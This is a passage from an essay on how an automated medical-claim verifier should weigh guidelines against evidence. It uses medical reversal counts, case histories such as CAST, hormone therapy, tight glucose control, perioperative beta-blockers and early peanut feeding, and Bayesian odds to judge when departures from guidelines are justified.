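The CDC had recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases, and the January 2026 revision cut that number to 11. Federal health officials said that the United States recommended more vaccines than comparable countries such as Denmark, that public trust had fallen and that some vaccines needed better trials. The AAP replied that no new evidence justified the changes, and that Denmark's schedule suits a small country with different disease rates and a different health system. The AAP recommended COVID-19 vaccination for the youngest children because they have a high risk of severe illness.

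The AAP and other medical groups also went to court. In March 2026 a federal judge put the January schedule on hold while the case continued. An appeal or a new decision could change the schedule's status again, so a verifier has to look up the schedule and any court order affecting it on the day of the question.

A verifier that ranks government agencies above professional societies would have marked the claim "All babies should get the rotavirus vaccine" correct in December 2025 and wrong in January 2026, and might have marked it correct again after the court's decision. No trial of the vaccine caused any of these changes. A verifier that ranked the AAP first would have marked the claim correct throughout, but only because its designers had settled the dispute in advance by choosing the AAP.

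The verifier would do better to separate claims about what an agency recommends from claims about what a vaccine does. The CDC schedule in force on the relevant date settles the claim "The CDC recommends rotavirus vaccine for all babies", whatever the AAP advises. "The vaccine prevents severe rotavirus illness" is a claim for trials and systematic reviews to settle, because Denmark's schedule and an American court order are not evidence of the vaccine's effect.

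The claim "All babies should get the vaccine" combines facts with a judgement about how much benefit justifies a universal recommendation. The verifier should state both positions and the reasons for them, then check the factual reasons. For example, it can look up how common severe rotavirus illness is in each country and whether the safety trials were as limited as officials said. If one side's factual reasons are wrong, the disagreement isn't only about values, and the verifier should give that side's recommendation less weight.

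## What medical reversals show about trusting established practice

A verifier that separates facts from values still takes many of its facts from guidelines and expert bodies, and these can all be wrong together. A medical reversal occurs when a later, better study finds that a practice in use is no better than a prior or lesser standard of care, such as an older drug, a placebo or no treatment. How far a verifier should trust advice because it is well established depends partly on how often reversals happen and whether anyone could have predicted them.

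### Three counts of reversed practices

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010, and sorted them by result and by whether they tested a new or an existing practice. Of the 363 articles on existing practices, 146 found the practice no better than a lesser one, 138 found it better, and 79 were inconclusive.

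*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered only randomized trials, published in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the subject of the earlier count, from 2011 to 2017. Of 3,017 trials, 1,373 tested practices that nobody used outside research, and 415 of the rest had negative results. The researchers then looked for a systematic review on each of these practices and removed 19 cases in which the review contradicted the trial, which left 396 reversals.

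In *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021) used similar methods on three cancer journals and found 64 reversals in 1,542 trials from 2009 to 2018. Doctors had been using the reversed practices for a median of at least nine years.

| Count | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one general journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
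| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three general journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues, three cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Only Prasad and colleagues report the share in the last column. The other two shares come from dividing the published numbers. Prasad worked on all three counts, so the threefold range probably comes more from differences in journals, field and counting rules than from who did the work. One difference in the rules is that the 2013 count included studies that weren't randomized trials, which accounted for about a quarter of its reversals.

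### Why the counts don't show how much current guidance is wrong

People often misread the 40% figure as the share of all medicine that doesn't work. *The fallacy of using observational study to guide medical treatment* (2021), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, repeats this mistake in its full title, which gives the share of useless procedures and drugs as about 40%.

The practices in the counts weren't a random sample. Researchers seldom spend millions testing a practice that nobody doubts, such as adrenaline for anaphylactic shock. Journals also select what they publish, and according to a post on the blog Science-Based Medicine, researchers are most likely to send a leading journal their surprising results, such as a new treatment that works or a standard one that fails. In the 2013 count, 77% of the articles on new practices favoured the practice, compared with 38% of those on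 existing ones.

Selection can also hide reversals. Companies have little reason to retest a product that already sells. Industry helped fund 78% of cancer trials over a comparable period, but only 41% of the studies that Haslam and colleagues classed as reversals. Haslam and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials are never published. Nobody knows whether, on balance, the counts overstate or understate how common reversals are in the rest of medicine.

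The trials can be wrong too. Herrera-Perez and colleagues generally counted a trial as negative if it did not show a statistically significant benefit, so a practice could be counted as reversed because the trial was too small to detect one. Their examples include the sleeping pill zopiclone, based on a trial with 16 people on the drug and 12 on placebo, and breast screening from age 40. The screening trial had 160,921 women, but its relative risk of death from breast cancer was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.04, which is compatible with a third fewer deaths. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended mammograms every two years from age 40.

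Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals. The reviews were inconclusive for 28%, and 20% had no review. In the cancer count, 64% had no meta-analysis.

A reversed practice isn't necessarily harmful. One trial on the list found that making intensive care staff wear gloves and gowns for every patient didn't reduce the spread of resistant bacteria. The practice wasted supplies but did patients no obvious harm. Compression stockings after a stroke, however, failed to prevent blood clots and caused more adverse events (5% of patients against 1%). A verifier that finds a practice on the list can doubt that it works, but needs separate evidence that it is dangerous.

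*eLife* published its reviewers' criticisms alongside the 396 reversals. The reviewers asked whether the definition was too permissive, since some of the practices might never have been widely used or in any guideline. They also objected that nobody had appraised the quality of the trials. Herrera-Perez and colleagues replied that each practice was either in a guideline or in documented use outside research, but accepted that this could range from occasional to nearly universal use. They also acknowledge in the published paper that they didn't assess the quality of the systematic reviews.

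Guideline panels have since dropped some of the 396 practices, so even a perfect count wouldn't give the error rate of the guidelines now in force.

The 2013 count covers established practices that somebody doubted enough to test, with results published in a leading journal. About as many failed as passed, so when a practice is under serious challenge, its long use by doctors is weak evidence that it works. We can learn very little from the counts about the many practices that nobody is challenging.

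### Drugs for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have them are more likely to die. By the late 1980s, drugs such as encainide and flecainide could suppress these beats, and doctors prescribed them widely because they believed this would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief by randomly assigning patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. Its organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide part early, in April 1989, because too many patients on the drugs were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. A third drug, moricizine, soon had similar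 results.

GRADE did not exist in 1988, but its rules are easy to apply to the evidence of that year. Certainty that the drugs suppressed extra beats was probably high. Certainty that they prevented deaths would have been low or very low. Suppressing beats is a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, and GRADE users rate down for that as indirectness. They would also have rated down for imprecision, because trials in the 1970s and 1980s had tested whether suppression improved patients' outcomes, but Wiki Journal Club, a site that summarises major trials, describes them as too small to be conclusive.

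Randomized evidence on a related drug, lidocaine, would not have helped much. *Effects of prophylactic lidocaine in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (MacMahon, Collins and colleagues, October 1988) reviewed 14 trials with about 9,000 patients. Those trials followed patients for between one hour and two days, whereas people took encainide and flecainide for months or years.

*The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers, 2015) describes a trial of a similar drug that finished in 1980. Nine men on the drug had died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers didn't publish until 1993, when they realised that their result could have served as a warning, so no verifier could have retrieved it in 1988.

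A search would have found apparent agreement about the heart rhythm drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the case. In this account, experts at a conference held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies disagreed about whether new drugs only had to suppress extra beats. The chairman, who had industry support, prevented critical discussion, and the FDA accepted suppression as a surrogate. Companies then published the same studies several times in leading journals. Even Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who had promoted the theory behind the drugs, thought that only a minority of patients needed them. A verifier that counted papers would have missed this dissent, but it would not have needed to know about the dissent if it had rated the evidence on deaths instead.

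Doctors reacted quickly to CAST. According to *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide*, sales of encainide, flecainide and similar drugs fell by 75%, while sales of the wider group they belong to fell by only 12% in the following year. Flecainide's label gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind the FDA uses, for patients with a previous heart attack.

Guidelines may then have become too restrictive. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that they extended the ban to another drug, propafenone, and to other forms of heart disease, such as thickened heart muscle, without relevant data. CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack. A verifier that cited it as evidence against flecainide in every kind of heart disease would overstate the trial's findings, though this doesn't show that the drug is safe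 for patients the trial didn't include.

### Hormone therapy to prevent heart disease

Doctors first prescribed hormone therapy for the symptoms of menopause. By the 1990s, hormones were among the most commonly prescribed drugs in the United States, and many women took them partly to protect their hearts. A 1991 pooled analysis of observational studies put the relative risk of heart disease among users at 0.56, and in 1992 the American College of Physicians advised that women at high risk of heart disease were likely to benefit from hormone therapy.

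The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus a progestin or to placebo. Its organisers stopped this part of the study in July 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), or about seven extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. Strokes, blood clots and breast cancers also rose, while hip fractures and bowel cancers fell. A year later, the final analysis of heart disease found a hazard ratio of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54). The trial was therefore much stronger evidence against a large benefit to the heart than for harm to it.

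Confounding is the most likely explanation for the earlier results. According to Why Evolution Is True, women who sought hormones may have been younger, thinner and healthier than those who didn't.

In 2001 a GRADE user would have started the observational evidence at low certainty. A relative risk of 0.56 falls just short of the halving at which Core GRADE users consider rating up. HERS, a trial published in 1998, had compared hormones with placebo in 2,763 women who already had heart disease and found a relative hazard of 0.99 (0.80 to 1.22). This was indirect evidence about healthy women, but it gave no reason to rate up. The claim "hormones prevent heart disease" would have stayed at low certainty or dropped to very low.

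Guidelines were already changing. In 2001 the American Heart Association advised against starting hormones to prevent further heart trouble in women with heart disease, and it considered the evidence for healthy women insufficient. In October 2002, three months after the trial stopped, the Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine use of the combined treatment to prevent chronic disease.

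Later work complicated the result. The average participant was 63, well past the age at which most women start treatment. In 2007 the investigators combined this trial with their trial of oestrogen alone and grouped the women by time since menopause.

| Years since menopause | Hazard ratio for coronary heart disease (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 (0.84 to 1.45) |
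| 20 or more | 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) |

The trend suggests that the added risk is mainly for women who start hormones late. It doesn't establish that starting early protects the heart, because the interval in the top row runs from a halving of the risk to a 16% increase. A longer follow-up in 2013, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues include among their reversals, again concluded that hormones are not appropriate for preventing chronic disease.

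In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone products for menopause. It kept the warning about cancer of the womb lining on products that contain oestrogen alone and act on the whole body. The government's announcement said that women who start within ten years of menopause may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as half. The trial results by age reasonably support softening a warning that alarmed younger women, but they are poor support for the claim about cardiovascular disease, because a halving is the most favourable end of the interval.

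A verifier should check each claim separately rather than treat the label change as overturning the earlier reversal. Whether the label warns of heart disease depends on the date and the product. That hormones relieve hot flushes was never in doubt. The claim that hormones started at 52 prevent heart attacks remained low-certainty after the announcement, which reported no new trial of it.

### Tight glucose control in intensive care

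Seriously ill people often have high blood sugar even if they don't have diabetes. In 2001 a trial in one surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, assigned 1,548 patients either to enough insulin to keep their blood glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, roughly the normal range, or to treatment only when it rose above 215. In the group kept near the normal range, 4.6% died in intensive care, compared with 8.0% in the other group. Several professional bodies soon recommended tight control of blood glucose, often for patients quite unlike those in Leuven.

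The evidence looked good in 2002 because a randomized trial had found a large reduction in deaths. But a careful rater would have seen problems with the trial: it took place in one hospital, the staff knew who was in which group, the researchers stopped it early, and most patients were recovering from heart surgery and received a lot of sugar by drip. The rater might have judged certainty to be moderate for similar patients and low for everyone else.

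By 2008 the weakness was much easier to see. The Leuven team had repeated the study in 1,200 medical patients, and hospital deaths did not differ significantly (37.3% with tight control, 40.0% without). A 2008 pooled analysis of 29 trials found a relative risk of death of 0.93 (0.85 to 1.03), while dangerously low blood sugar was about five times as common with tight control.

In 2008, the year before the reversal, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggested keeping glucose below 150 mg/dL, a less strict target than Leuven's. The campaign, an international group that writes guidelines on severe infection, rated this advice 2C under GRADE, meaning a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence. A verifier that read the rating along with the advice would have known how weak its support was.

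NICE-SUGAR, a trial with 6,104 patients in several countries, followed in March 2009. It compared a blood glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL with a target of 180 or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients in the lower-target group had died, compared with 24.9% in the higher-target group, an odds ratio of 1.14 (1.02 to 1.28). About three months later, the two main American associations of diabetes specialists jointly advised a target of 140 to 180 for most patients.

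Hospitals were slower to change. In *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units* (2015), Niven and colleagues found that US intensive care units adopted tight glycemic control slowly and steadily after the Leuven trial, but moved away from it little or not at all after NICE-SUGAR.

### Beta-blockers before surgery

Surgery strains the heart and beta-blockers reduce that strain, so giving them before an operation seemed likely to prevent heart attacks. The first DECREASE trial, run from Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and published in 1999, tested this in 112 high-risk patients having surgery on their blood vessels. Within 30 days, 3.4% of those given the beta-blocker bisoprolol died of a cardiac cause or had a heart attack, compared with 34% of those not given it.

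A tenfold reduction from a drug with modest effects elsewhere should have raised suspicion. The trial was small and unblinded, and the researchers stopped it early. Other trials over the next few years found no clear benefit. A 2005 review in the *BMJ* pooled 22 trials and called the evidence encouraging but too unreliable for firm conclusions. In 2007, someone using GRADE would probably have rated the evidence as low quality.

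POISE, published in 2008, had 8,351 patients, far more than all the earlier trials combined. Patients who took the beta-blocker metoprolol had fewer heart attacks (4.2% against 5.7%) but more strokes (1.0% against 0.5%) and more deaths (3.1% against 2.3%; hazard ratio 1.33, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74).

POISE did not settle the matter, because its dosing gave a plausible reason to set it aside. Its patients started on a high dose hours before surgery, whereas the DECREASE patients started on a low dose well in advance. In 2009, another DECREASE trial, with 1,066 patients, again found a large benefit. Of the patients on bisoprolol, 2.1% had a cardiac death or heart attack, compared with 6.0% of those not taking it. That year, a European Society of Cardiology panel chaired by the lead investigator of DECREASE recommended beta-blockers before high-risk surgery.

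In late 2011 Erasmus dismissed him for breaches of research integrity, which he said were unintentional. Further inquiries found the 2009 trial's data unreliable. In 2013 a group of British cardiologists pooled the nine trials left after excluding the DECREASE studies. In these trials, starting a beta-blocker raised the risk of death by 27% (1% to 60%). The European and American guidelines changed in August 2014, six years after POISE and nearly three years after the dismissal.

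In 2010, the year before the scandal, a verifier using GRADE could have reached moderate certainty for low-dose bisoprolol started early. GRADE users don't rate down for inconsistency if they can credibly explain it, and the difference in dose and timing was a credible explanation. They assess whether a trial's methods could have distorted its results, but they assume that the patients and measurements existed as reported. Even in 2013, a check for retractions might well have missed the problem, since the news came from a university inquiry.

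One sign that a program could have detected was that the strongest support for the low-dose approach came from a single research group. Repeating the analysis without each group in turn takes little computation, and in 2010 it would have shown that the benefit depended on the Rotterdam group's results. That is a good reason to withhold a confident verdict until another group repeats the finding, though it doesn't prove misconduct, because a group may get better results by doing something better.

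### Which reversals were visible in advance

The heart rhythm drugs and hormone therapy had weak evidence for the outcome that mattered, and a verifier could have known this from the type of evidence alone. The evidence for tight glucose control looked fairly strong in 2002 and weak by 2008. The evidence for beta-blockers before surgery was shaky in 2007, then looked better in 2009 because of a trial that nobody should have relied on.

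Haslam and colleagues describe another case that looked sound at first, the cancer drug olaratumab. The FDA approved it for sarcoma in 2016 because of a small randomized trial. Thousands of patients received it before a larger trial found no survival benefit in 2019. A GRADE user could have objected to the size of the first trial but not to its design.

Abandoned medical practices often seem to have been adopted on weak evidence. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 109 publications on how medicine abandons practices. Only 16 gave the original reason for adopting the practice, and in 10 of those it was observational research. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research at Stanford, also attributes many failures to adoption on little or no evidence (interview with Ipaktchian, 2012).

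These four cases don't show that a low rating predicts a reversal. All four are known failures, which makes their weaknesses look more obvious than they were. A fair test would also rate the evidence for the 138 practices that trials reaffirmed, as it stood the year before each was reaffirmed, which none of the three counts did. Many of those practices may have rested on equally weak evidence. A verifier that rejected every low-certainty practice would have been right about hormone therapy but wrong about an unknown number of treatments that work. In 2001, the best verdict on the claim that hormone therapy prevents heart disease was that the evidence did not settle it, even though many doctors believed it.

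### How long reversed practices last

Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) write in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* that abandoning a practice has depended on evidence, social values, cultural tensions and political influence, "but not necessarily in that order". The cases above fit this. Sales of encainide and flecainide collapsed after a trial in which the drugs more than doubled deaths, whereas intensive care units barely changed their practice after a trial that found a smaller difference. Niven and colleagues found that active efforts to change practice were the most likely to work. Only two of the 109 publications they reviewed discussed how to stop an abandoned practice from coming back.

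Reversed claims also persist in the literature. *Medicine is quick to adopt practices* (2017), a blog post, says a 2007 *JAMA* paper co-written by Ioannidis found that large parts of the medical community took ten years to stop citing refuted practices. The paper itself, *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, gives more specific evidence from citations of well-known studies whose claims trials had later contradicted, including the claim that vitamin E prevents heart disease. In 2005, five years after a large trial had found no benefit from vitamin E, half of the articles citing the original studies were still favourable to the claim.

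This matters to a verifier because its corpus keeps the older papers as new ones are added. Suppose researchers publish 20 papers a year on a treatment for ten years, all of them favourable, and then a large trial finds that it doesn't work. Even if every later paper reported the reversal correctly, it would take another ten years at the same rate for them to equal the 200 older ones. If half of the later papers stayed favourable, as with vitamin E, the corpus would hold 250 favourable papers and 50 unfavourable ones after five years. A search that returned 20 of them at random would include about 17 favourable ones. Favouring recent papers would help only a little, since half of those would also be wrong.

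Most of these papers would carry no warning, because the authors had honestly reported what they found and the journals had no reason to retract them. Reversals therefore have to be recorded by practice, not by paper. Before accepting a claim that a treatment works, the verifier should run a separate search for the largest randomized trials that measured the outcome in the claim, whatever the first search returned. It could also keep a list of reversed practices and check each claim against it.

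The 396 reversals could start such a list, though each entry would need checking. Compiling them took about 7,000 hours, according to Herrera-Perez and colleagues. Each entry should name the patients, the treatment and the outcome that the trial tested. An entry that read only "hormone therapy: reversed" would lead the verifier to reject a correct answer about hot flushes.

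## Judging reasoning that departs from a guideline

A list of reversed practices helps only after someone has recorded the reversal. Before that, a departure from the current guideline may be correct because the guideline is out of date, or it may be a mistake. A verifier that only compares the answer with the guideline can't tell which.

### Following the guideline and being right

In 2000, a doctor who advised feeding peanut butter to a baby with severe eczema went against American guidance. A trial published in 2015 found that such feeding greatly lowers the risk of peanut allergy. A verifier that could give only one verdict would have marked the doctor's advice wrong, though it had established only that the advice didn't match the guideline.

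Researchers who study doctors have the same problem. Most of the studies covered by *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy* classified care as either adherent or non-adherent, although departing from a guideline can be the better choice for a patient with other illnesses that the guideline doesn't address. The results depend on how researchers treat such cases. *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals' response* looked at professionals who suspected child abuse, and did not count a skipped step against them if they had a valid reason. Adherence was higher than the researchers had expected from earlier studies.

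A verifier should therefore report two results, one on whether the answer follows the guideline and one on whether the evidence supports it.

### Kinds of departure

The 2025 dorvane guideline sets half the standard dose for people over 75. A model's answer about an 80-year-old woman could depart from it for several reasons.

| Kind of departure | Invented example | What the verifier needs before passing it |
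|---|---|---|
| Exception the guideline allows | The guideline permits the full dose above 100 kg, and she weighs 110 kg | The wording of the exception, and her weight in the case details |
| Patient unlike those studied | She is on dialysis, and the dorvane trials excluded people on dialysis | The trials' exclusion criteria, and evidence that dialysis changes the drug's benefits or harms |
| Newer evidence | A 2026 trial found that the full dose works better in people over 75 | Sound, independent studies of the outcome that matters, which the guideline panel had not seen |
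| Different patient values | She refuses the drug because she doesn't want yearly kidney tests | Her own stated preference, and correct figures on what she is giving up |
| Different country's rule | She lives where national guidance sets the full dose for all adults | Her location, and that country's current rule |
| Plain error | The model gave the usual adult dose from memory | Nothing would justify passing it |

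When an answer departs from a guideline without giving a reason, the verifier should look for one in the case details before failing the answer, because the model may have had a reason and not stated it.

The argument that a patient is unlike those studied is easy to abuse, because every patient differs from the trial average in some way. Australian cancer doctors interviewed for *Clinical practice guideline adherence in oncology* said that trial participants were generally younger and healthier than their own patients, and a third reported changing the recommended treatment according to what they thought a patient could tolerate. These adjustments may well be good medicine, but a difference between patients matters only if it changes the balance of benefit and harm, and the verifier needs evidence that it does.

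When an answer departs from a guideline because of a patient's values, the verifier should check the facts but not judge the preference. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) cites trials of blood thinners such as warfarin in atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. About 5% of untreated patients have a stroke each year. Treatment cuts that risk by 68% on average, to about 1.6%, but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. Some patients will refuse the drug because they fear a bleed more than a stroke. The verifier should pass an answer that respects their refusal, but fail one that justifies it by claiming that warfarin doesn't prevent strokes.

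A verifier should also separate claims about what another country allows from claims about whether a treatment works. In March 2021 the European Medicines Agency advised against using the antiparasitic drug ivermectin for COVID-19 outside trials, but noted that Czechia and Slovakia had temporarily allowed its use under national law (EMA, 2021). It was correct at the time to say that doctors in Slovakia could prescribe ivermectin for COVID-19, but not that Slovakia's decision showed that it worked.

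### The case for deference

A guideline panel has usually read far more of the evidence than a single answer cites, and its members have treated patients. When doctors depart from guidelines, they often seem to lack a good reason.

Abaluck and colleagues examined the records of nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 US veterans newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Guidelines advise doctors to base treatment on the CHADS2 score, which gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. Before doctors first mentioned the score in their notes, they treated about half their patients, almost regardless of risk. Afterwards they treated low-risk patients somewhat less often and high-risk patients slightly more often, but still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

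The doctors might have known something about their patients that the score leaves out. To check, Abaluck and colleagues used data from eight randomized trials to estimate how much different patients gain from warfarin. Differences in benefit that the score missed explained very little of what the doctors did, and overall the doctors allocated treatment about as well as a random rule would have. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 18% more strokes for each bleed caused. The 24% figure in the paper's abstract is for an improved guideline that uses everything the trials showed about who benefits.

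Doctors' own explanations are consistent with this. In a worldwide survey on chronic hives, *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, 339 doctors said they didn't follow a guideline or deviated from one. The most common reason, given by 44%, was that they relied more on their own experience. Only 9% disagreed with the recommendations, and 8% thought guidelines weren't revised often enough.

Deferring to the guideline also protects a verifier from persuasive writing. A language model can write a fluent case, with references, for almost any treatment, so a verifier that judged departures by how well they were argued would approve many bad ones.

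The best reply is that Abaluck and colleagues studied an unusually good guideline. The CHADS2 score explained about two thirds of the estimated variation in how much patients benefit, and few recommendations have such a well-tested basis. Their method also can't detect good reasons that nobody recorded, although adding measures of fall risk, bleeding risk and how reliably patients took their pills made little difference. A verifier can ignore persuasive rhetoric if it looks up the cited studies itself.

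### The case against deference

Guidelines lag behind the evidence. *Clinicians' and Patients' Experiences and Perceptions on the Prevention and Management* of surgical wound infections found that some clinicians knowingly ignored hospital guidelines because these were out of date or lacked detail. Even a current guideline may rest on little more than expert opinion, and it is written for typical patients, who can differ a lot from the patient in question. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that warfarin reduces stroke risk by 10 percentage points in patients near the top of the range of benefit and by 4 points in those near the bottom.

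People with medical knowledge also follow guidelines slightly less when they are the patients. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson et al., 2022) compared doctors and their close relatives with similar people in Sweden, using 63 guidelines on medication. Adherence was 54.4% among people without a doctor in the family and 3.8 percentage points lower among those with one. If guidelines were always best for the patient, one would expect doctors and their relatives to follow them more. The gap was larger where the clinical reasons for a recommendation were weaker, which suggests that the doctors were using some judgement.

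However, the Swedish study measured what people took, not whether it made them healthier, and doctors may be overconfident about their own families. The gap is also small compared with the 46% non-adherence among everyone else, most of which can't be due to expert judgement.

Defenders of guidelines can also reply that weak evidence for a recommendation doesn't make the alternative any better supported. In January 2021 Eric Osgood, a reader of a medical blog, asked why US officials wanted large trials before dropping their advice against ivermectin, when about 85% of the recommendations from the country's infectious disease society rested on observational studies or expert opinion. His complaint about double standards was fair, but later trials showed that lowering the standard for ivermectin would have led to the wrong answer.

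Philosophers disagree about how to defer to an expert. Some think the expert's judgement should replace one's own, because a less competent person who adjusts it will usually make it worse. Others treat it as strong evidence to be weighed with everything else. The doctors in the warfarin study illustrate the danger of adjusting. But if a verifier let guidelines replace its judgement, it could never detect an outdated one. Weighing is the better policy, provided the guideline starts with much more weight than the alternatives and only evidence can reduce that weight.

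### How much evidence should change the verdict

Bayes' rule shows how large an advantage means in practice. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the departure is right than if it is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of departures are right, so the odds start at 1 to 19, and that a new study's result has a likelihood ratio of 20.

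| Evidence for the departure | Odds | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One study | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| The same study and a second report of it (ratio 1.1) | 22 to 19 | 54% |
| Two independent studies of equal weight | 400 to 19 | 95% |

One impressive study only makes the departure about as likely to be right as wrong. The second report adds little because it would probably agree with the first whether or not the departure was right. If the verifier mistook that report for a new study, it would be 95% confident in the departure when the evidence justifies only 54%.

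A ratio of 20 is also correct only if the study is honest and competent. Suppose a sound study would be positive 80% of the time if the departure is right and 4% of the time if it is wrong. Suppose also that one study in ten is fabricated, or so badly run that it would be positive either way. The chance of a positive result becomes 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.82 if the departure is right, and 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.136 if it is wrong. The ratio falls from 20 to about 6, so one positive study raises the probability that the departure is right from 5% to only 24%, and two raise it to 66%.

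If one study in ten is bad, the ratio can't exceed 10, however large the reported benefit. A striking result from a trial that nobody has checked is therefore much weaker evidence than its *P* value suggests.

### Where the starting probability could come from

The 5% in the example is arbitrary, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI systems. Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures. But they studied doctors and a single treatment, and their result can't be converted into a percentage of right answers.

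Two results from earlier sections give a rough range for how often a departure from a guideline is justified. New evidence changed the direction of only one of the 113 Spanish recommendations, which suggests about 1% for answers that reverse a guideline's advice. The audit of the cardiology verifier suggests a higher rate for departures in general. Of the 371 refuted claims that didn't agree with the guidelines, 23% were correct according to an outside source or followed a different edition. The audit covered one system in one specialty, and some of those claims may have concerned points the guidelines didn't cover.

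The choice of starting probability makes a large difference. If each study has a likelihood ratio of 20, a starting probability of 1% rises to 17% after one study and 80% after two. A starting probability of 20% rises to 83% after one and 99% after two.

The reversal counts would be a poor source for this number, because they cover only practices already in doubt. The people who run a verifier would do better to have clinicians judge a random sample of the departures it encounters, and to keep separate figures for each kind of departure and for strongly and weakly supported recommendations. An answer that relies on an exception in the guideline doesn't need the calculation, since the verifier can read the exception.

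### Early peanut feeding

The claim here is that feeding peanut to babies with severe eczema lowers their risk of peanut allergy. British guidelines in 1998 and American ones in 2000 advised keeping allergenic foods from infants at high risk. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended waiting until age three to introduce peanuts. A medical textbook on Skyscape says this advice rested partly on studies in which infants who were given special formula and started allergenic foods late got less eczema. Eczema isn't peanut allergy, and the studies changed the formula and the timing of the foods together, so someone using GRADE would have rated this evidence down for indirectness.

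In 2000 a verifier would have found little evidence that feeding infants peanut early prevents peanut allergy, and it shouldn't have passed that claim. It would also have had little reason to pass the opposite claim, that avoiding peanut prevents the allergy.

By 2008 the advice to avoid allergenic foods had been dropped. *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports that studies had consistently failed to show that avoidance prevented food allergy. The AAP's revised guidance didn't specify when to start allergenic foods, according to an NEJM summary for clinicians. Early feeding therefore no longer departed from the guideline, but a verifier that still had the 2000 version in its corpus would have kept treating it as a departure.

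By then there was also some evidence in favour. Du Toit and colleagues had found that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. Israeli babies usually started eating peanut at about seven months, while British babies typically had none in their first year. A tenfold difference is large enough for Core GRADE users to consider rating up the certainty of the evidence, but Britain and Israel differ in many other ways, so the best verdict was still that the evidence didn't settle the matter.

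The LEAP trial, published in February 2015, settled the question for many infants. Du Toit and colleagues randomly assigned 640 babies aged 4 to 10 months, all with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until they were five. Among those with no reaction to an initial skin test, 1.9% of the peanut eaters and 13.7% of the avoiders had a peanut allergy at age five. Among those with a mild reaction, the figures were 10.6% and 35.3%. Parents knew which group their child was in, but the researchers diagnosed nearly all the children by giving them peanut under supervision, and used a blinded test for those who seemed likely to react.

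The trial didn't include babies with larger skin reactions, and seven of the babies assigned to eat peanut reacted to their first supervised dose. A verifier should therefore have passed "early peanut lowers the risk for babies like these" but not "give peanut at home to any baby with severe eczema".

Within months, a consensus statement, Fleischer (2015), supported early feeding, and formal guidelines followed in 2017. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the guidelines recommended introducing peanut early for infants at low risk and, after testing where appropriate, for those at high risk. *Randomized Trial of Introduction of Allergenic Foods in Breast-Fed Infants* (2016) studied 1,303 babies to investigate the separate question of whether early feeding helps infants in the general population.

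### Ivermectin for COVID-19

The claim that ivermectin reduces deaths from COVID-19 at first had much more impressive numbers behind it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had recommended against the drug in August 2020. Around the end of that year, Andrew Hill, a researcher at the University of Liverpool, presented a pooled analysis of randomized trials in which the drug cut the risk of death by 83% (relative risk 0.17, interval 0.08 to 0.35).

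Paul Sax, an infectious disease specialist at Harvard, discussed the analysis in NEJM's *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2021). Sax thought the data looked stronger than they ever had for hydroxychloroquine, another cheap drug, which had failed in trials, but not yet strong enough to change practice. No peer-reviewed journal had published any of the trials. Doses and endpoints varied, and in some trials patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. One reader replied with a link to a website listing 44 studies, all positive. Another, Andrew Pavia, objected that pooling badly flawed data doesn't strengthen them.

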